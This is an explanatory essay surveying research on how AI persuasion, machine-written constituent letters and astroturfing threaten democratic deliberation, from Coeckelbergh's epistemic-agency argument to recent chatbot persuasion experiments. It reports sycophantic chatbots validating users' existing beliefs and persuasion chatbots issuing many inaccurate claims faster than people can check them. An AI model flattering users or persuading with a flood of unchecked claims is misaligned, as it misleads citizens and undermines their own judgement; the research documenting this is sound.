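# Scholars' warnings that AI persuasion threatens democratic deliberation

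## What are deliberation and epistemic agency, and how might AI weaken them?

Deliberation is the part of democracy in which citizens and their representatives exchange reasons before a decision and stay open to changing their minds. Political theorists who put it at the centre of democracy think that counting votes is not enough. If a town has to decide whether to close its main street to cars, they think people should hear one another out before voting. Shopkeepers might explain when their deliveries arrive, a bus driver might describe the detour, and parents might talk about the crossing by the school. By the time they vote, people have had to answer objections, and a few have changed their minds.

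Deliberation requires people to have some accurate information, to defend their view in front of neighbours who dislike it, and to be able to give it up. This depends on what philosophers call epistemic agency, the control a person has over how she forms and revises her beliefs. The control is never complete, since nobody can believe that a street is closed just by deciding to. But a person can check a source, ask for the other side's case, or admit that she never had much reason for what she thought.

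Since 2022 several writers have warned that AI will damage this process. Much of their concern is with large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can write and converse. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on these models. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner worry about machine-written letters to legislators. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, worry about AI lobbying. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, starts with the beliefs that citizens bring to the discussion.

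### Persuasion and manipulation

All these warnings rely on a distinction between two ways of changing someone's view. Persuasion gives reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation uses deception or other means that bypass the person's judgement. For example, a shopkeeper at a town meeting is persuading if she presents traffic counts, but manipulating if she invents an accident.

Most real cases are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in a revision of March 2026, groups most of the rival definitions under bypassing reason, trickery and pressure, and finds problems with each. If manipulation means hidden influence, then nagging and guilt trips do not count, because their targets notice them. If it means any influence that is not rational, then graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for a job interview both count.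 Even accurate information can mislead because of what the speaker chooses to leave out. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, treats manipulation as a form of power and says that distinguishing it from persuasion is both important and difficult. Coeckelbergh (2024), in *Respuesta a las reseñas de Mark Coeckelbergh*, a reply to reviewers of an earlier book, lists the line between acceptable influence and manipulation among the questions that still need work.

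### Coeckelbergh's argument

Coeckelbergh first set out the case in *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* (2022), published in *AI and Ethics* a few days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The AI discussed in the paper is mostly the machine learning behind social media feeds, search engines and targeted advertising.

Coeckelbergh holds that democracy needs epistemic agency on both "thin" conceptions, which require citizens only to vote every four or five years, and "thick" ones, which require them to take part in discussion. Discussion needs it because there is little point in a debate among people who cannot revise their views. Voting needs it too, because if someone else has planted a voter's beliefs, her ballot no longer expresses her own judgement. Only authoritarian governments can do without citizens who think for themselves. He argues that AI endangers democracy by making it harder for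 people to form and revise political beliefs, through deliberate manipulation, epistemic bubbles, and a habit of treating statistics as the default kind of knowledge.

In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, a longer treatment in the journal *Social Epistemology*, Coeckelbergh (2025) illustrates each route with Claire, a character the philosopher Patrick Bondy used in a debate about whether belief is voluntary. Claire grew up among white supremacists and came to believe that people with her skin colour are superior to others. Later she learns that no scientific evidence supports the belief. Coeckelbergh adds AI to her surroundings and asks whether she can still give up the belief.

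Coeckelbergh warns that AI can be used to manipulate people deliberately. In his hypothetical example, someone who wants to spread racist beliefs uses AI to profile a woman named Claire from her online behaviour and sends her propaganda to match. His real-world case is Cambridge Analytica, which used Facebook data to target voters by personality type for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Software sorted the voters and tested thousands of versions of an advertisement before the campaign chose one. He objects that such an advertisement influences Claire without her knowledge or consent, even if everything in it is true. He gives no figure for how many voters the campaign swayed, so the case is much better evidence of the campaign's aims and methods than of its effect.

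A recommender system can create an epistemic bubble without anyone intending it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes an epistemic bubble, where other voices are missing, perhaps by accident, from an echo chamber, whose members have learned to distrust every outside voice. Suppose Claire is a white supremacist, and a recommender system shows her more of what she and her friends already click on. She hears only other white supremacists, and because an algorithm selects what she reads, she never meets the objection that might have made her reconsider. An echo chamber is harder to leave than a bubble, because showing her the opposing view will not help if she already distrusts whoever holds it.

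Suppose an AI system shows Claire that white people in her society tend to be more successful. The correlation may be true, but it doesn't explain why the gap exists or support a belief in white superiority. Claire may keep that belief anyway, because she gets the correlation without effort, while the research on causes takes time to find and read.

This last route is the weakest. Coeckelbergh (2023) told an audience in Oxford that he was not so sure about it and wanted to hear what others thought. In the same talk he applied it to ChatGPT, because the program works from statistics about which words occur together. That confuses how the program works with what it can write. A model built from word statistics can still write a paragraph on the causes of racial inequality, and what matters for Claire is the content of the answer. Neither paper offers evidence that people who use AI look for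 causes less often than people who read newspapers, which are also full of unexplained percentages.

### Free in principle

Coeckelbergh insists that none of this takes away Claire's freedom, since nobody forbids her to change her mind. But she can keep her old belief without effort, while dropping it means searching, reading and arguing against most of what appears on her screen. He compares her position with that of someone facing a nudge, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for steering people's choices by rearranging the options without removing any. For example, a supermarket might put snacks beside the till while still selling apples.

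The comparison fits some of his cases better than others. A nudge is deliberate, but a bubble may form by accident, so the 2022 paper limits the comparison to people who exploit bubbles or statistics on purpose. Philosophers also disagree about whether nudging is manipulation at all. Its defenders point out that some influence is unavoidable, since a surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. This reply works against a campaign that designs what a voter sees, but not against a feed that narrows by itself, so Coeckelbergh's argument about such feeds has to rely on the loss of control alone.

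He also grants that part of Claire's difficulty has nothing to do with machines. Her belief is part of the story she tells about herself, so giving it up means becoming a somewhat different person. He holds that what people believe depends partly on their will and partly on their surroundings, a position he calls "medium voluntarist."

### What chatbots add

Coeckelbergh (2025), in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, extends the argument to chatbots and lists five risks. The most obvious is falsehood, since a chatbot may make things up by accident or a campaign may use one to produce lies. Citizens who argue from false premises cannot give one another good reasons. If falsehoods become common enough, people may also stop being able to tell what is true. He draws here on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that totalitarian rule thrives on people who have lost the distinction between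 fact and fiction. Information bubbles, by contrast, make people too certain, as each group treats its own truth as the only one.

The other two risks are newer. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that chatbots produce "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning text produced without concern for whether it is true. Coeckelbergh fears that citizens will become equally indifferent to truth, so that the most skilful rhetoric wins. This seems a big leap, because a system can lack any concern for truth and still give mostly accurate answers, and a citizen who checks them need not become indifferent. Drawing on John Wihbey, Coeckelbergh also worries that models trained on old text, and increasingly on other models' output, will keep public knowledge stuck in the past. Democracies need to notice what people have only just begun to want, including feelings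 that nobody has written down. Chatbots that search the web are less likely to give stale information, but they still miss what nobody has written down.

How much these warnings matter depends on one's theory of democracy. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that citizens should do no more than choose which elite governs them. Someone who agrees with him can accept all of the warnings and still worry mainly about false claims at election time. Someone who thinks citizens should debate and decide issues together, as in a town meeting, has more reason to worry.

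Coeckelbergh also says that chatbots are worse than search engines, which can mislead people too, because developers build chatbots to produce convincing text. *Position* (2026) attributes the difference to the form of the answer. A search engine returns a ranked list of competing sources that the user has to compare, whereas a chatbot does the searching, sorting and explaining and gives one fluent reply. The paper describes this as a transfer of epistemic agency from the user to the system. There is some evidence that people do stop checking. Furlanis and Cerovac (2025), in *Human-AI Political Symbiosis*, cite a 2023 experiment in which 70.8% of the participants with access to ChatGPT relied on its responses, often without looking any further. Reliance alone is not a loss of agency, since people often have good reason to rely on encyclopaedias and doctors.

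Chatbots may also create a bubble around a single user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that a user who asks about a belief she already holds is likely to get a validating reply, in part because developers train chatbots on human feedback. The paper models a perfectly rational learner who receives a stream of confirming evidence, and tests the model in an online experiment where people try to discover a rule with an AI agent's help. It concludes that conversations with validating chatbots can produce beliefs far from reality. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that a long exchange with an attentive partner can feel like thinking for oneself. A user may therefore not notice the effect.

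For Claire, the change could go either way. A flattering chatbot might confirm the beliefs she grew up with. But *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' agency, cites a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which language models substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which researchers had largely thought intractable. Claire could also privately tell a chatbot about doubts that she might lose friends for voicing at home. Coeckelbergh acknowledges that AI may do democracy some good, but sets those benefits aside in the 2022 paper to study the dangers.

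### His remedies, and the critics who want more AI

The chatbot paper ends by proposing research on rules for how these systems should handle knowledge, regulation of the companies that make them, independent journalism, and education that prepares people to take part in politics and teaches them the limits of AI. In *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What To Do About It*, Coeckelbergh (2024) goes further and calls for "democratic AI", which developers would design from the start around public values. In a review of the book, *Mark Coeckelbergh Wants “Democratic AI” to Build a Common World*, Ahn writes that this could include reworking tools like ChatGPT to reduce polarisation and counter misinformation. The book does not call for banning platforms such as TikTok, and it discusses public ownership of digital infrastructure without committing to one model. Ahn thinks it leaves unclear how the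 citizens who define the common good would work with the experts who carry it out.

Tomislav Furlanis and Ivan Cerovac accept most of these warnings but doubt the usual remedies. Education, they argue, tends to miss the people who need it most, because those who believe false stories are also the hardest to reach with corrections. Even a successful correction may not undo all the effects of a false story. Parents who learn that the study linking vaccines to autism was fraudulent, for example, often stay wary of vaccines. Regulation of public platforms does not cover private WhatsApp groups, court cases are slow, and clumsy enforcement can restrict the freedom it is meant to protect. Furlanis and Cerovac therefore propose using more AI, in a partnership with humans they call symbiosis. In its weak form, citizens use AI as a tool for particular democratic purposes. In its strong form, humans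 and AI depend on each other for democracy's survival.

Coeckelbergh's book already recommends something close to the weak form. The strong form looks like the problem he started with, since a citizen who cannot navigate politics without an AI partner has handed over much of the control that Coeckelbergh wants to protect.

### What is special about AI?

Coeckelbergh acknowledges that newspapers, parties, churches and friends have always shaped what people believe. Small communities had their bubbles, and he suggests that Fox News could be one too. But he argues that AI makes this influence faster, more far-reaching and more closely tailored to the individual. Village rumours mostly stayed in the village, and newspapers and television had editors who checked at least some of what went out.

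The 2022 paper holds that deepfakes, the realistic fake videos that AI can produce, will make citizens doubt their own eyes and even feel "epistemic shame" beside machines that deceive better than any human can. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), a general critique that does not single out Coeckelbergh, the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote argues that deepfakes are much less worrying once we see how far our trust in recordings depends on social norms, and that faked pictures have a long history. Habgood-Coote told Marketplace, in *Should we worry about deepfakes and an epistemic apocalypse* (2023), that American newspapers at the end of the 19th century altered every photograph they printed to some degree, and that journalists then developed norms against faking. This precedent is somewhat encouraging, but it is easier to hold a few hundred editors to a norm than everyone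 with a phone, which is roughly Coeckelbergh's point about editors.

A better argument that AI's influence is new is that so many people use the same few systems. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) grants that other people may still influence our beliefs as much as AI does, or more, but adds that a model update can push many users' beliefs in the same direction at once. A newspaper's slant can also do this, unlike a friend's bad advice, but rivals can read the paper and answer it in print. Other people don't see what a chatbot tells a user in private, so they can't object to it.

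### How strong is the evidence for bubbles?

The evidence on online bubbles and echo chambers is mixed, as Coeckelbergh acknowledges. His 2022 paper cites work by Elizabeth Dubois and Grant Blank, who found that people interested in politics use a wide variety of media, which weakens the effect of echo chambers. It also cites research that found polarisation falling. In Oxford, he called the research on the diversity of views online inconclusive. He therefore argues only that bubbles damage epistemic agency in so far as they exist. His 2025 paper in *Social Epistemology* keeps this condition but does not cite the contrary studies, so someone who reads only that paper could think the evidence is stronger than it is.

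The Dubois and Blank finding is limited to people who already follow politics. Others may see only the information that reaches them. Claire's example cannot settle whether bubbles do serious harm, because she already wants to change her mind, and Coeckelbergh notes that such a wish may come from encountering contrary information. If bubbles do cause such harm, the people harmed most would be those who never form that wish.

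### How much loss is too much?

Coeckelbergh's papers refer to "some degree" of control and to belief revision becoming "more difficult", but they set no threshold. This is a weakness, because almost anything can make a belief harder to revise, including a good education in the opposite view. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) offers one possible threshold, which is that a person keeps her epistemic agency as long as she understands the limits of what she has delegated and can step in effectively when she reaches them. Researchers could test this by checking whether users can trace an answer to its sources, catch its mistakes and revise their first judgement. By that standard, Claire has lost little agency if she knows that software ranks her feed and can find information outside it, but she has lost a great deal if she takes the feed for a fair picture of the world.

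The standard applies to one person, but a threat to democracy also depends on how many people fall short of it and how badly. Coeckelbergh's best reply is that his papers explain why a loss of epistemic agency would matter to a democracy and how AI might cause it, but don't try to measure it. The size of the loss is an empirical question, and he told his Oxford audience that research might support some of his claims and weaken others.

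## What happens when AI can write citizens' letters to government?

Coeckelbergh warns about how citizens form their views, while Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, who teach government at Cornell University, are concerned with how citizens pass those views on to officials. To deliberate on the public's behalf, legislators need some idea of what people think and which issues they care about, and they have long learned this partly from letters.

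### Why effort matters

A letter gives an official an argument, which she can weigh whoever wrote it, and evidence that somebody cared enough to write. Suppose a state senator receives 300 letters against closing a rural hospital. Each took perhaps half an hour to write, and few people spend that long on something that hardly matters to them. The senator can infer that the hospital matters to a good number of her constituents, even if every letter makes the same point. She can no longer infer this once one person with a chatbot can produce 300 different letters in a few minutes.

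A poll would tell a legislator how many people want to keep a hospital, but some of them may not have thought about it before the pollster called. Kreps and Kriner (2023) point out in *How AI Threatens Democracy* that most citizens know little about policy. Legislators therefore have good reason to respond most to people with strong views, and mail helps identify them.

Citizens' messages were already a weak signal before AI, since advocacy groups let supporters send a prepared email with a click. Kreps herself told Cornell's Kate Blackwood that the move from letters to email was arguably bigger than the move from email templates to AI (Blackwood, 2023, *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*). But an official who sees the same template 300 times can recognize and discount it, and AI makes that harder by wording each email differently.

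### The crude fakes of 2017

Astroturfing means faking grassroots support or opposition, for example with letters that no real constituent wrote. The best-known American case came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all data the same. Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (2017) counted 21.7 million submissions in four months. Only 6% were unique, and seven comments, each submitted many times, made up 38% of the total. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second.

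Repetition alone doesn't prove fraud, because real people also submit form letters. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* attributes about 8.5 million of the fake comments to the broadband industry, which wanted the repeal, and 7.7 million to a 19-year-old college student, who opposed it.

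In one batch of 86,237 comments, software disguised the copying by swapping phrases within a fixed pattern, so that "a betrayal of net neutrality" became "a betrayal of the open Internet". No two comments were identical, but Pew's researchers easily recognised the pattern. A language model can change the argument and the personal story as well as the wording. An essay on the blog Schneier on Security (2021) warned that investigators had caught the 2017 campaign because it was crude and that AI would produce much more convincing fakes.

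### Kreps and Kriner's experiment

In 2020, Kreps and Kriner tested AI-written letters on state legislators. They describe the experiment in *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* (2023), an article for the Brookings Institution. Cornell undergraduates wrote letters from the left and from the right on six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers then trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, on 12 of these letters, one for each side of each issue, and had it generate 100 letters per side. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, or four to five each, and counted the replies, reasoning that a busy legislator would not answer an obviously robotic message.

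Legislators replied to 17.3% of the students' emails and 15.4% of the AI's, a statistically significant but small difference. The rates were virtually identical on gun control and health care. The AI's rate was slightly higher on education, though that difference could be due to chance, and about four percentage points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

Some legislators told the researchers afterwards how they spot fakes. One noticed an email in which "Rebecca Johnson" claimed to be a single father. Others look for details about the district, or represent so few people that they can recognise a false name. Kreps and Kriner expect members of Congress, who represent far more people, to find this harder.

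The experiment shows that legislators found the emails credible enough to answer. It does not show that any of them changed a vote, or even came to think that an issue mattered more. It also did not test the effect of a large volume of mail, because four or five emails are too few to make a legislator think that the district is widely upset. The comparison is also limited because the students' letters were written for the experiment, so both kinds of constituent mail were invented. A legislator who could tell that neither came from the district would have ignored both.

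Current models rarely make the kind of mistakes GPT-3 made, such as the single father called Rebecca, and a campaign can supply the name of a street or a local school. AI letters would therefore probably pass more easily today than they did in 2020. The 2020 result doesn't show how much weight legislators now give to letters, and they may have become more suspicious since ChatGPT appeared.

### Representation, accountability and trust

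In their 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, Kreps and Kriner argue that AI threatens three things that democratic government depends on. The experiment bears on one of them, representation. Officials who cannot tell real letters from fake ones may misjudge what constituents want and how much they want it. Regulators may make the same mistake, since they invite public comment before making the many detailed decisions that legislators leave to them.

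Elections hold officials accountable to voters, but citizens can vote against those responsible for a bad decision only if they know who made it. False stories about what politicians have done could therefore weaken that accountability. The letters experiment provides no evidence on this, because it tested legislators, not voters.

Kreps and Kriner argue that AI can damage trust without persuading anyone. They think political views are hard to shift, so false content may change few minds. But they share Coeckelbergh's fear that people surrounded by falsehoods will lose track of what is true, and they expect those people to fall back on party loyalty. Officials can lose trust too. If a senator suspects that half her mail is fake, she will pay less attention to the letters constituents wrote themselves.

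This last point complicates Kreps's optimism. She told Blackwood that democratic institutions had adapted to new technology before and would do so again, and Kriner suggested that legislators could rely more on district polls and town meetings. They probably can, but if they adapt by discounting letters, honest letter-writers lose some of their influence even if no fake fools an official.

Kreps and Kriner also put some hope in software that detects AI text, which they say can be almost 90% accurate. But suppose 100 out of 1,000 letters are machine-written and the software is right nine times out of ten about both kinds. It would flag 90 of the machine-written letters and 90 of the 900 from real people, so half the flagged letters would be genuine.

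### The clean-air vote in Southern California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 to reject rules meant to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. The rules would have set sales targets and put fees on gas appliances. The agency estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

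The agency received more than 20,000 comments against the rules before the vote. Most items on its agenda get fewer than ten. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* (2026), a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, traced the comments to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, an opponent of the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid.

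The agency's staff contacted 172 of the people named on the comments. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent a comment and three knew nothing about it. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* (2026), also reports that several messages came from one CiviClick address under different people's names. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written.

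The three disowned letters are serious, but they don't show that 60% of the 20,000 were fake. The other 167 people never answered, and people who discover a forgery may be more likely to reply than people who remember sending an email. The agency said it could not draw a conclusion about the whole batch. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says the campaign contacted more than half a million people in the region, so many of the comments may have come from real opponents.

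It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of them. Clevinger denies using it in this campaign but confirms that the company offers AI tools for personalising messages. The evidence does not fully support the reprint's headline.

The effect on the vote is just as uncertain. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said in a sponsored magazine article that they helped change the outcome. But he was advertising the campaign and had reason to exaggerate. The board also faced pressure from almost 40 local governments that opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor who had threatened to challenge them in court. Still, two votes the other way would have reversed the result, so the campaign would not have needed to sway many people.

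In March 2026, twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules. That June, Patrick Sisson reported in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that the agency still had not concluded that the comments were AI-generated.

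Similar complaints came from the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people denied sending comments about air-quality rules that appeared under their names. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the supposed senders knew nothing about the messages. Both campaigns used platforms that advertise AI, but the names could have been forged without it.

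The California case supports the concern about astroturfing much better than the concern about AI. It also suggests that small agencies are more vulnerable than the FCC. Twenty thousand comments would have been less than a tenth of one percent of the FCC's 2017 total, but an agency that usually gets only a few comments has little experience judging thousands.

### Schneier and Sanders on lobbying

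Schneier and Sanders think AI will go beyond flooding governments with letters. In *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy* (2023), they imagine a system that studies the network around a bill and finds the legislators with the most influence over it. It might pick an undecided committee member whom few lobbyists court. It then works out which interest group that member listens to, drafts a suitable message, and perhaps calculates how large a donation the group would need. Human lobbyists already do all this, but their expertise is scarce and expensive, and most firms work in a single state. AI could do it faster and in every state at once.

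Much of this would be persuasion and not manipulation, even if software chose which legislators to approach. The trouble is that only some interests could afford to put their reasons before every important legislator, and that a donation is not a reason. Schneier and Sanders accept that cheap AI might give ordinary people some of the help that only rich clients can buy now, but they expect powerful institutions to gain most, because lobbying still needs money and people who can meet legislators in person.

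This was a forecast, and *Defending against AI Lobbyists* (2023) called such a system "still-hypothetical". The California campaign only partly resembles it. Klink praised CiviClick for knowing which residents would respond to the message, which is a way of targeting citizens rather than legislators.

*Public Pressure*, a study of older campaigns that covers millions of comments on draft federal rules, finds that public-interest organisations mobilise most of the comments and that astroturf by narrow private interests accounts for far fewer. A few large advocacy groups dominate these campaigns. If officials stop paying attention to the number of comments, these groups lose one of their main tools, while companies whose lobbyists deal with officials directly lose very little. Schneier and Sanders could therefore be right that AI will favour the powerful, even if the powerful send few fake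 letters.

### AI writers against AI readers

Schneier and Sanders (2025) give more space to AI's benefits in *Rewiring Democracy* than they did earlier. They argue that AI could help citizens build consensus and organise, and help civil servants enforce rules against companies that evade them. They think whether AI spreads or concentrates power depends on how people develop and use it.

*Is AI Good for Democracy?* (2026) describes an arms race over constituents' mail. Citizens and campaigns use AI to write more and longer comments, and officials then need AI to read them. Congressional staff already use AI for correspondence. Any advantage is likely to be temporary because the other side can adopt the same tools, but AI companies profit whichever side is ahead. Citizens lose out if officials use AI to dismiss them with automatic replies.

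The same essay contains a good argument for AI letters. Agencies can dismiss a general comment ("please protect our air") more easily than a specific one, but most people don't have time to learn the details of a regulation. A chatbot can help a nurse with asthmatic patients connect what she sees at work to the relevant clause. A letter that took her five minutes is weaker evidence of effort, but it may be a better contribution to deliberation. How much AI damages public comment therefore depends partly on whether officials read comments for their arguments or count them.

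The U.S. Congress never made clear whether agencies should consider public opinion in the comments or just look for relevant information, according to Brookings' *Democratizing and technocratizing the notice and comment process*. An agency that looks only for information could ignore 20,000 repetitive emails, though someone would still have to sort them. Elected officials are less likely to ignore them because they have to think about the next election. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Will ChatGPT Break Notice and Comment for Regulations?* (2023) gives a less alarming assessment than Schneier and Sanders do and argues that existing safeguards on submitting comments prevent the system from being overwhelmed. Those safeguards did not protect the air board, a regional body outside the federal system, which had to guess who had written to it.

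In *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* (2026), Schneier and Sanders argue that the line between help and fraud depends on power. They approve of AI that helps a citizen describe her experience to a legislator and object to AI that helps a corporation misrepresent the public. The examples are clear, but power is the wrong test, because a small charity can deceive a legislator by signing strangers' names to its letters, and a large company can send one honest letter in its own name. The essay's other test, whether someone is committing fraud, works better.

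Even that test doesn't account for the loss of effort as a sign of how much someone cares. Sisson mentions a British service that lets people register an objection to housing projects and then automatically files it against every project under review. The person and the opinion are real, so there is no fraud, but a planning officer can no longer tell whether the objector cares about this project.

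### What they would change

Schneier and Sanders don't want governments to rely on AI-text detectors, which they consider too imprecise. They worry that detection would shut out people who use AI to translate or to express themselves, and they doubt that stricter identity checks would weaken powerful groups. Instead, they would limit campaign contributions, require fuller disclosure of who pays for lobbying, and increase the penalties for organisations that benefit when AI impersonates constituents. In 2026 they also proposed antitrust action against the large AI companies and publicly run alternatives to those companies' models. In one of the *Essays* (2026) on Schneier's website, they urge candidates to use AI to listen to voters, citing examples from Japan and Scotland.

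Disclosure would have helped in Southern California, where the public still does not know who paid for the emails. Identity checks are more useful than Schneier and Sanders suggest, since a confirmation message to each named sender could have caught the letters that three people disowned. The air district is considering a system that would verify that a person is behind every comment. In February 2026, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced a bill that would let public agencies ignore comments generated by AI. Agencies would first have to identify those comments, and a badly drafted rule could also exclude a nurse who used a chatbot to write about her own experience.

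Like Kriner, Schneier and Sanders also want more contact in person. Attending a meeting still takes an evening, so it shows that someone cares. But meetings also exclude people. Kelly Hickler, a planner who advises on public engagement, told Sisson that online comments let officials hear from shift workers, carers and disabled people who struggle to attend. Schneier and Sanders therefore propose paid leave for civic meetings, childcare and accessible buildings, which would help people take part without making letters easier to fake.

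## How far does AI move people's political views?

Kreps and Kriner counted how many legislators answered AI-written letters, but did not measure whether the letters changed anyone's mind. Since then, researchers have had chatbots argue about politics with tens of thousands of ordinary people and measured how far those people's views moved.

Campaigns usually move people very little. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, citing earlier work by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman. In a town with 10,000 voters, that is fewer than 100 votes, which could decide a close race but not most others.

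Experiments on AI mostly report a different measure, the point shift. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, or their support for a candidate, from 0 to 100. Researchers compare the average change in their ratings with that of a control group that does not get the persuasive message. A point on this scale is not a percentage point of the vote. Someone whose support for Kamala Harris rises from 20 to 24 has moved four points but will probably still vote for Donald Trump.

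### Chatbots in three election campaigns

In December 2025 *Nature* published a study by Hause Lin and colleagues that tested chatbots arguing for presidential candidates in the United States and Poland and for party leaders in Canada. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the American experiment, in which the researchers asked 2,306 people how likely they were to vote for Trump or Harris, then randomly matched each person with a chatbot that supported one of the two. They instructed the chatbot to be respectful, acknowledge the person's views and use facts.

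Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris after a chat about policy with a pro-Harris model, according to Cornell University's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). A pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. The larger shift is about four times the effect of advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect".

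The effects were much larger elsewhere. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced double-digit shifts. This may be because Americans had spent years forming an opinion of Trump, while few people in Massachusetts had thought much about psychedelics. The same reason could partly explain the results in Canada and Poland, since Mark Carney and Karol Nawrocki were both new to electoral politics.

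All the participants had volunteered and knew the AI would try to persuade them. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, adds in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* that the researchers did not measure how anyone voted.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of these effects in a larger British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. Their ratings moved an average of 9.4 points relative to the control group, and 15.2 points among those who had disagreed at the start.

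The preprint reports 76,977 participants, while Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, puts the number of people at more than 42,000. The higher figure probably counts some people more than once because they took part repeatedly. Either way, the sample is large enough to detect small differences between kinds of chatbot.

Personalisation, which has worried people since Cambridge Analytica, added only 0.43 points when the researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and sometimes details such as age, gender and party. This weakens the idea that AI persuades by tailoring its words to each person's personality. However, the experiment did not test profiles built from years of online behaviour, or a campaign's ability to choose whom to contact.

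The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Supplying a lot of facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

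Many of those claims were false. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. They also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points on average, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

Falsehood itself does not seem to make a chatbot persuasive, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Rand suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more factual claims runs out of true ones.

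Training also mattered more than size. The researchers estimate that ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o of roughly the same size differed by 3.5. When they gave a small model that anyone can download a second program to pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies, its effect rose from about six points to nine, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. A campaign would therefore not need the newest system or its maker's permission.

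### AI against champion debaters

A chatbot that is more persuasive than a television advertisement might still be less persuasive than a good human advocate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert humans in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants did not know whether their partner was a human or a machine.

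The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 points, and AI moved views by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

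Next, the researchers coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters wrote longer messages and used more facts, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. The AI still led by about four points. It tied with the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed.

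This result suggests that AI won largely because it wrote more. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. The debater's writing speed was only 34 words a minute, though, and a champion debater can speak several times faster. The experiment shows that AI is better at persuading people by text, which is how it would reach most voters, but not that it would beat the same debater, or a canvasser, in person.

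The number of claims also makes it harder to call all of this persuasion, which requires that people have a real chance to inspect the reasons they are given. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims works out to one roughly every 23 seconds. Participants were free to check each claim, but few could have done so in that time. They were also bad at spotting false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

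### From opinions to actions

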